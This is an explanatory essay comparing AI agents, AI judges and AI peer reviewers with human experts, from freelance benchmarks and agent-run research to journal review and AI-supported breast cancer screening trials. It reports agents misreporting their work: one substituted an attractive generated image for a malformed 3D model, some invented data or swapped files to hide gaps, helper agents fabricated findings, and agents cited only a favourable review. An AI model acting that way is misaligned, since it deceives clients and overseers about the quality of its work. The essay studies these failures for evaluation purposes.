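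The same report describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four older models, then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

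These figures imply that the judge wrongly accepted at least 11.7% of GPT-5.5's projects, so it caught at most 88% of the unacceptable ones. That catch rate would be respectable for many human reviewers, but so much of the work was bad that at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted should have failed. To estimate how much bad work will get through, a company therefore needs to know how often the agent fails as well as the judge's catch rate.

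One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge could go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect its geometry, and an agent with weak computer skills may not be able to do that. The testers still found AI criticism useful earlier in the process, when results improved after a second agent criticised each draft and the first revised it.

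Tests of office work add the problem of finding the right material. For *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the digital workspaces of five workers, such as a logistics manager and a researcher, with 20,476 files in all. In each of the 388 tasks, an agent must work out which files matter and how they relate. Each task has about 19 criteria. Some check decisions the agent makes along the way, because it can write a plausible summary from an obsolete version of a document. In May 2026, the best agent met about 60% of the criteria and agents averaged 43.3%, while people working with AI tools reached 80.7%.

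An agent's average score with partial credit can be much higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both figures for 122 professional workflows, which a program grades against hidden answers. On November 23, 2026, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4% with partial credit but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. If completed tasks earn full marks, the rest averaged about 58%. A reviewer would therefore often receive work that is mostly right and have to find the errors. On Snorkel's own test of insurance underwriting, where the evidence is incomplete and spread over several places, the best model had a pass rate of 30.5%.

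These tests mainly judge the finished product. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents worked, step by step. They hired 48 freelancers and recorded their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, then gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper. They wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye.

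Their work was also worse, and they often hid the gaps. Some invented data so that the result looked complete. Others could not read the files they had received and fetched different ones. A reviewer who sees a finished spreadsheet may have no reason to suspect either. Newer agents may do this less often, but the fake bathroom picture from 2026 suggests the problem was not limited to the 2025 models.

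In the recordings, freelancers who used AI to help with their usual steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who let it take over steps worked 17.7% slower. Most of the slowdown came from checking and fixing what the AI produced, whereas the chaining model assumes that one quick check can cover a long run of steps.

None of these tests covers everything a professional does. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The freelance projects, for instance, involve no conversations with the client and no work that runs for months. Someone has already turned a vague request into a clear brief, which is a large part of the expertise in many jobs.

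### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful case because agents can run the experiments and the field has experts who can judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differ from its training data. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

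Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. It could start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering. Nine of the eleven experts who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

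The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own first attempts. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on changed data dropped six approaches within fourteen hours and tried no new ones in the remaining 110 hours. It then argued from its few failures that no such detector could exist, which the reviewing author called "a huge leap".

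The O-ring model fits this pattern better than a model of twenty equally reliable steps. The agents completed dozens of technical steps well, but a few poor decisions about what to test and when to start again made the result worthless. They would probably have done very well on a test of the separate steps, because it would have included plenty of coding and little of this judgement.

Over fifteen rounds of the experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the authors made later. But it listed the fatal objections among many small ones, no one in the process decided which mattered, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed better data. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although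 the other reviewers disagreed.

We can't tell from this how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" where the authors saw a clear failure. More encouragingly, helper agents invented or misreported findings five times, and the agent in charge, which the researchers had told to double-check the helpers' work, caught each case before the final draft. Estimates that multiply the reliabilities of individual steps leave out this kind of correction.

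The rejections need careful interpretation because the authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample is only two papers, and the agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing. Some of the researchers who ran the study also disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the researchers released the reviews and much of the underlying material, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. That agent spent its $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Stronger models have come out since, and the results may not hold for them.

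Agents have done much better in research where a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human results at training a small language model quickly and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In this kind of research, an agent can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever raises the score. It doesn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking or whether the evidence answers it.

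This difference matters for the claims that AI companies make about their own research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence that AI is beginning to improve itself, and a language model judged those sessions. The Remote Labor Index is a reason for caution, because its AI judge was accurate for older models but overrated newer ones by a factor of two or more. Anthropic's judge may be better, and code is easier to check than a bathroom design. But a rising score from an AI judge could mean that the work is better, that it is more likely to get the judge's approval without being better, or some of both, and only human grading of a sample would show which.

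A company could run a shadow evaluation on its own workflow. For example, an insurer could give agents the original documents from recently settled claims, hide the outcomes, and ask the handlers who settled those claims to grade the agents' complete files. The handlers would need to open the underlying documents, since a summary can hide invented data. They would also need to grade a fair number of files, because even if the agents got thirty out of thirty right, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

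## Comparing AI reviews with expert reviews in science

The best comparisons of AI and expert reviewers come from peer review, in which researchers assess a colleague's manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Some journals publish the reviewers' reports, so researchers can compare an AI report with a human one on the same manuscript. Several groups did this in 2026, and the AI reviews lost in some comparisons but won every time in one.

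Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the quality of a review. They can ask which review people prefer, how many of a review's criticisms are correct, or whether it helps an editor make better decisions. Suppose a manuscript has a fatal flaw, such as a mislabelled control group. One reviewer writes three pages of correct advice about the figures but misses the flaw, while another writes four lines that identify the flaw but get a reference wrong. The author may well prefer the first review, and it contains more correct criticisms, but the editor needs the second. Nearly all the evidence so far is about preference or correctness rather than editors' decisions.

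### How often human reviewers agree

The two papers in the shadow evaluation were submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review about 10% of its submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The committees disagreed on about 26% of all the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and about 23% in 2021.

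These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If both had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but a second committee would still have produced a very different programme. Overall agreement was 77% in 2021, but a reviewer who rejected every paper would have matched a committee's decisions about as often. A similar figure for an AI reviewer would therefore be as uninformative as the FDA's 98% for redaction.

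Comparing rankings avoids that problem. *Just Ask the Model*, a study of 60 working papers in economics and social science, found that GPT-5 Pro's ranking of their overall quality agreed with an expert's at least as well as two experts' rankings agreed with each other. Agreement between experts is a fair benchmark, but it is lower than it sounds because each expert's rating mixes the paper's quality with that expert's own tastes and oversights. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.4, a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all experts would correlate at about 0.63 with each of them. A model that only reaches 0.4 is well short of that, and it could reach 0.4 partly by recognising polished writing.

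Expert reviews done without AI, which these comparisons need as a baseline, are also becoming harder to find. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half had used AI while reviewing, sometimes against the rules. Some of the "human" reviews in recent comparisons may therefore be partly the work of AI.

### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, received over 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited more than 28,000 people to assess them, and also gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent pipeline that produced the AI reviews.

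The system first converted each PDF into text with simple formatting and gave the model both versions. It then examined the paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage received the findings of the earlier ones. In the evaluations and correctness stages, the model could run Python to test the paper's mathematics and code. In the significance stage, it could search the web for related published work.

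The model then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and contradictions with the paper, and revised it. An automated check looked for problems in the finished review, such as hints about the authors' identities, and a person inspected the critical ones. The organisers put 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the output by hand before processing the rest. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

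In terms of the five degrees, AI was a second reviewer and did not replace any human reviewer. Each paper had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and papers that advanced received more. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and the senior committee members who made the decisions could see it alongside the human reviews.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated each review on nine criteria, on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews scored higher on six. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Human reviews scored higher on the other three, because respondents thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and were more likely to contain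 technical errors and unhelpful suggestions.

Respondents chose whether to answer, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most one paper in forty. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and an author whose paper was just rejected may resent a human review that recommended rejection more than an AI review that made no recommendation. That could help explain why authors favored the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did, although authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

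Committee members had more mixed views, with 46.6% agreeing that the AI review found something a human reviewer would have had trouble catching and 49.4% agreeing that it missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

### Planting errors to measure a catch rate

Biswas and colleagues also tested AI reviews on papers with known errors, because a survey can't measure what share of errors a review catches. A language model made 783 altered versions of papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, each with one added error, and a judge model decided whether the review of each version identified the error. The full system caught 63.9% of the errors, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 42.9%. Organisations that say they "use AI to review" could mean either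 set-up.

The catch rate also depended on the type of error. The full system caught 76.4% of the errors in correctness but only 44.8% of those in significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. The significance stage alone had caught 53.2%, so the system found some of these errors but left them out of its final review, and someone who reads only that review can't tell that this happened.

No human reviewers took the test, and the main results don't include a rate of false flags. Language models may also find errors written by a language model easier to spot. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) discusses a preprint by Brian and colleagues that did compare how many errors planted in clinical trials AI and human reviewers found. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but thinks this exercise has little in common with ordinary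 review in the life sciences. That is a reasonable worry about using planted errors alone, because a paper can be free of mistakes and still address a question that can't be answered with its data, as the agents' papers did in the shadow evaluation. Still, only a test of this kind can measure what share of known errors a reviewer found.

### What 45 scientists thought of 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues examined the criticisms in the human and AI reviews one by one. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, all with published human reviews. They gave the AI reviewers the version of each manuscript that the human reviewers had seen. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as agents. They could open the supplementary files and code, and could search the web but not visit the publisher's site.

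Then 45 scientists with matching expertise spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones, and, for those that were at least marginally significant, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced | Papers on which the review matched or beat the top-rated human |
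|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong nearly twice as often as the top-rated human's (13.8% against 7.7%), but its correct criticisms were more often significant, so it scored higher on the combined measure. That lead was statistically significant, while the other two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human's. The comparison is demanding for AI because the scientists chose the best human reviewer for each paper after reading all the reviews.

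The last column gives a different impression. When the same scientists judged whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on slightly under half of the papers. A likely reason is that the AI reviews were shorter. Kim and colleagues told each AI reviewer to make at most five criticisms, and it made about four on average, while the top-rated humans made about ten.

Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five points as a handicap for AI, but it could also be an advantage. A reviewer limited to five points will choose the strongest, while a person who adds six small corrections to five serious criticisms gets a lower percentage. In absolute numbers, the top-rated humans made about five good criticisms per paper and GPT-5.2 made about two and a half.

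Another test by the same group suggests that the limit kept AI reviewers from making some good criticisms. GPT-5.4, a newer model, made 7.4 criticisms per paper when allowed up to 15, instead of 3.6. It raised 42% of the good points that humans had made, up from 27%, and about 95% of its own criticisms were still good. However, an AI judge scored this test. On nearly the same papers, that judge approved 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists approved 60%. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was also too lenient. We therefore don't know whether longer AI reviews are as good as shorter ones.

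The scientists' comments help explain the percentages. Their most frequent complaint was that AI lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that researchers at the CERN laboratory keep this information internal and are not expected to share it. AI also reported things missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction in detail.

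On the other hand, AI did work that people skip. When reviewing a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 opened the paper's code and found that the main text and the published algorithm didn't clearly describe the same method. The expert was impressed and admitted that checking code takes too long to do regularly. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and about 82% of these were correct.

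Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms appeared in another human's review of the same paper, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27%. Replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer would therefore change coverage very little. Replacing a whole panel would change it more, because three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the humans' criticisms, and their reviews were far more alike than human reviews are.

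Expert ratings are an imperfect standard. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on significance only 60% of the time. Raters also knew which reviewers were AI, at least when they compared whole reviews. The selection of papers is a bigger limitation for anyone considering replacing human reviewers. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI would have stopped papers that should have been rejected.

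### Paid experts against Claude

In October 2026, two Harvard researchers reported a much more lopsided result in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

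In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the other, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs and chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Even if those judgements were fully independent, the editors' true rate of preference could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, which is still a clear majority.

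The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result. King told Times Higher Education, in *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does.

King and Worthington also found no invented sources in the AI reviews, and about a third as many incorrect claims as in the human ones. Kim and colleagues, however, found that AI was wrong more often than the best human reviewers. The newer model in King and Worthington's study may be more accurate. The two groups may also have counted different things. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, but a reviewer can describe a manuscript accurately and still draw a bad criticism from it, especially if the reviewer doesn't know the field. It is hard to say how much of the gap between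 AI and human reviewers has closed until specialists rate the newer reviews one criticism at a time.

### What critics say the comparison missed

Several objections concern the use of AI models as judges. These models may prefer text that sounds like AI, and Li cites research suggesting that they think alike. King and Worthington anticipated this and had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner notes that the AI reviews were still judged better, as they were when the comparison was limited to reviews of similar length. The political scientist Paul Musgrave therefore seems mistaken when he says that King and Worthington offered no test to separate form from substance.

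Musgrave has a stronger point about what the judges read. King and Worthington describe the overall ranking as "made from the reviews alone". Li similarly complains that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. Without the manuscript, a judge can tell that a criticism is clear, specific and plausible, but often not whether it is right or whether it is the one that matters. The separate check of claims against the manuscript partly addresses whether a criticism is right, but does little to establish its importance.

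Musgrave also objects to the scoring. The judges assessed reviews against a list of topics, whereas he thinks that a good human reviewer picks out the most important problems and ignores the small ones. The instructions at rapidPeer asked for comprehensive reviews and told reviewers not to concentrate on whether the paper suited a journal. This suits a model that reads the last table as patiently as the first paragraph. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that a language model generated the criteria, that the editors may have lacked knowledge of the papers' fields, and that almost all the papers were quantitative. (King and Worthington say that the collection also includes purely qualitative studies, which is compatible with there being very few.)

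None of these critics thinks AI reviews are worthless. Erz has used language models on his own drafts for years. Musgrave gave King and Worthington's paper to Claude Opus 5.5, found the process fairly satisfactory, and used the model's criticisms in arguing that the paper's conclusions went too far.

Li objects mainly to the work that AI reviews create. In an ordinary journal, authors must answer every comment point by point, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 on one paper. AAAI's authors did not have to answer the AI review this way, so journal authors may not approve of AI reviews as much as they did. In Kim and colleagues' data, an AI review makes about four criticisms, of which 14% are wrong, so an author has to rebut roughly one mistaken point for every two AI reviews. That is slightly fewer than for the top-rated human reviewer, who makes more points. At the same error rate,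 an author would have to rebut about four mistaken points in a 30-point review, and would also have to answer many correct but trivial ones.

Li's conclusion that AI review is generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers" is too strong, because authors and reviewers in the AAAI survey preferred AI reviews on most criteria. Li's conclusion does fit a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which, by Li's account, authors rated human reviews higher on everything but clarity and politeness.

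King and Worthington do not seem to have replied directly to Li or Musgrave. On October 28, six days after the first version of the paper, they released a new one with a separate section on robustness checks and a discussion of remaining threats to their conclusions. In both versions, they state that they did not measure how much revisions improved the papers or how science as a whole would change if journals switched to AI reviewing.

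King and Worthington cite two recent comparisons from actual journals, with mixed results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues asked two editors to rate reviews without telling them which ones AI had written, and the editors rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models, manuscripts and measures of quality, any of which could explain the conflict. For example, an AI review can be better written and organised than a human one and still raise fewer distinct points.

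### From better reviews to better decisions

Editors use reviews to help authors improve their papers and to decide which papers to publish. Turner thinks King and Worthington have shown that AI can do the first job. A paper he co-wrote in March 2026 proposed limiting AI to quality control and leaving judgements of novelty and feasibility to people, but he now thinks that division may be too conservative. He would still leave publication decisions to an accountable editor with human reviewers, because the experiment didn't test AI on those decisions.

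The AAAI survey comes closest to showing whether AI reviews affect decisions. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The AI reviews may rarely have contained anything decisive, or members may have already made up their minds. Nobody checked whether the changed evaluations were better than the original ones.

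King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers by default. Authors would run the journal's official AI prompt on their own paper and submit the resulting review with their response. The editor would read both, perhaps with a second AI review from a private prompt, which would make it harder for authors to tailor their papers to the AI. The editor would call in human reviewers only when necessary. The safety of this triage depends on whether the editor can tell from these documents which papers need a specialist. Times Higher Education quotes King's doubt about whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science".

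The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal still ban reviewers from using AI. In November, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explained the journals' concerns that an AI company could train on a confidential manuscript and that a journal can't verify which kind of model a reviewer has used. A journal could avoid most of these problems by running the model itself, under a contract that forbids training on manuscripts, but it would still need evidence that its decisions had not become worse.

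### A test to run before dropping human reviewers

A journal could get that evidence from an experiment that borrows from NeurIPS. For each paper in the trial, it would collect human reviews and AI reviews, then randomly assign one set to each of two editors, who must not confer. For some papers, the editors would instead receive separate sets of human reviews. The journal needs this control group because editors often disagree even when both have human reviews. If they disagree on 25% of papers with two human sets and on 27% when one set comes from AI, AI has made little difference to disagreement. If the figure rises to 40%, the journal has to find out which editor was right.

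To do that, specialists who don't know which reviews each editor saw would read the disputed papers in full. They should also read a random sample of the papers that both editors accepted, because human and AI reviewers can miss the same flaw. Conferences have already randomised review on a large scale. In 2025, ICLR, another AI conference, ran a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI agent nudged human reviewers to make their comments more specific. That trial tested AI as an adviser to reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a journal should do without human reviewers.

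Since serious flaws are rare among ordinary submissions, the journal should also plant some. Authors could volunteer manuscripts, and experts in the field, rather than a language model, would write the errors. These should include poor choices of method and unwarranted claims of novelty as well as calculation errors. The journal should record whether the editor acted on each error, since a review that lists the fatal problem as item 23 may not have helped.

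Showing that AI reviews are not much worse than human reviews takes many manuscripts. Suppose human reviews lead editors to act on 60% of planted errors, and a journal would accept AI reviews if their rate were no more than ten percentage points lower. If the two are equally good, the journal needs about 380 altered manuscripts in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that AI reviews meet this standard at the usual significance level. With 150 in each group, it would have the same chance of ruling out only a loss of about 16 points or more, and most editors would probably consider a loss that size too large. Small journals would have to pool their trials to get enough manuscripts.

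Researchers with ordinary submissions should answer the reviews point by point, as usual, and record how long it takes. The specialists can then compare the revised papers with the originals, which would supply the measurement that King and Worthington left out. The journal should decide in advance how many AI criticisms to allow, and repeat at least the planted-error test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

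The results may differ by type of error, as they did at AAAI. If AI reviews matched human reviews in checking statistics and code but not in judging whether the field accepts a method, the journal could stop recruiting a statistical reviewer and keep the specialist.

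## Checking AI review against later outcomes

In some fields, later outcomes show whether an expert was right. If a radiologist clears a breast X-ray and the woman finds a tumour a year later, the diagnosis goes into a cancer registry. An outcome like this doesn't depend on how well a review is written or on a judge's taste, so it settles many of the arguments that peer review leaves open. When two editors disagree about a paper, by contrast, the journal has to ask another expert who was right.

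Outcomes take years to arrive, though, and by then the AI may be out of date. They also reveal missed diagnoses more reliably than unnecessary treatment. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, but when doctors find and treat a small one, nobody learns whether it would ever have harmed the patient.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. Breast screening is the better guide here because a second expert already checks the first.

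### Two readers and the cancers they miss

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Finding one extra cancer therefore takes roughly 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of radiologists.

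Even with two readers, breast cancer screening in Germany detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most of the rest are interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be aggressive, so their number is a good measure of how well a screening programme works.

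Radiologists could not have caught every interval cancer at screening, because some grow quickly afterward and others don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31%. Lång and colleagues cite 20 to 30% for highly suspicious signs.

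### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reader. It enrolled about 106,000 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each examination, the image archive randomly assigned it to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not.

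In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they also saw the program's marks on suspicious areas, but only after first reading the images without them. They had instructions to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.

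The researchers also set a safety limit that allowed them to stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 with double reading, so they continued. The final figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval-cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

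| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. That would save about 970 hours if they read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, but nobody timed the work. Radiologists also called back 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed.

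The main result was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method could be worse by more than a stated margin. Lång and colleagues had set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing that possible loss against the saving in readings. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI met the criterion for non-inferiority.

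AI passed narrowly. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. With so few interval cancers, equal rates in the two groups would have put the upper end of the confidence interval at about 1.34, and AI would have failed. It passed because its group had somewhat fewer interval cancers, which could reflect either chance or a real benefit.

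The 20% margin is also looser than it seems. It allows about 19 more interval cancers than the 93 in the double-reading group. If only 20 to 31% of interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram, readers in that group overlooked between 19 and 29. Overlooking another 19 would raise that number by at least about two thirds. The trial's results make an increase that large unlikely, but they only narrowly rule it out.

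The rise in the share of cancers found, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Two random groups of the same size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had about 65 more in total. Chance probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Some of the extra cancers would have turned up in the other group at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms raises the share found, even though treating it harms the patient.

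Some signs suggest that most of the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should give better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers if AI mainly finds them earlier.

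### Why a radiologist still reads every image

MASAI supports removing the second reader from most examinations. It doesn't test removing the first, because at least one radiologist looked at every image.

The interim data show why someone might want to go further and leave low-scoring examinations unread. Of the 244 cancers radiologists found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, only six were in the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Leaving those women's examinations unread would have eliminated about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed those six cancers. But radiologists also considered symptoms the women reported, while Transpara scores only the images. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of those called back had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

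A hospital elsewhere might also lose more than Skåne did by dropping the second reader. Second readers in the Swedish programme could see the first reader's opinion, so they were less independent than German ones. Experienced radiologists did most of the reading, all of it at one centre with one make of mammography machine. The trial's two years of follow-up can't rule out slower effects, such as the loss of skill that some researchers fear in colonoscopy.

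Transpara has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to almost the same share of interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's images so that researchers can rerun them with later versions. The reruns will show which examinations a new version would send to two readers, but not how radiologists would have responded to its scores.

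### What PRAIM adds

The German PRAIM study was over four times as large, following 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every examination in both groups, so the study tested AI as an aid to double reading, not a replacement for part of it.

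The software was made by Vara, a company whose staff were among the authors. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The outcomes for women whose warnings the radiologists rejected will be clearer after a few more years.

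With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They also called back slightly fewer women. The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use AI. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The difference was only about 8% before statistical adjustment. The adjustment held up when the researchers tested it in several ways, but they had to change their original analysis plan to make it, which a randomised trial wouldn't have required.

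More than half of PRAIM's extra cancers were in situ, compared with 30% of MASAI's, so unnecessary treatment is a greater worry in PRAIM. The 2025 paper doesn't report figures for interval cancers, which its authors planned to study after two to three years of follow-up.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. But the calculation counts a cancer as missed only if radiologists found it, so it leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked. This weakens what otherwise seems a strong case for leaving those examinations unread.

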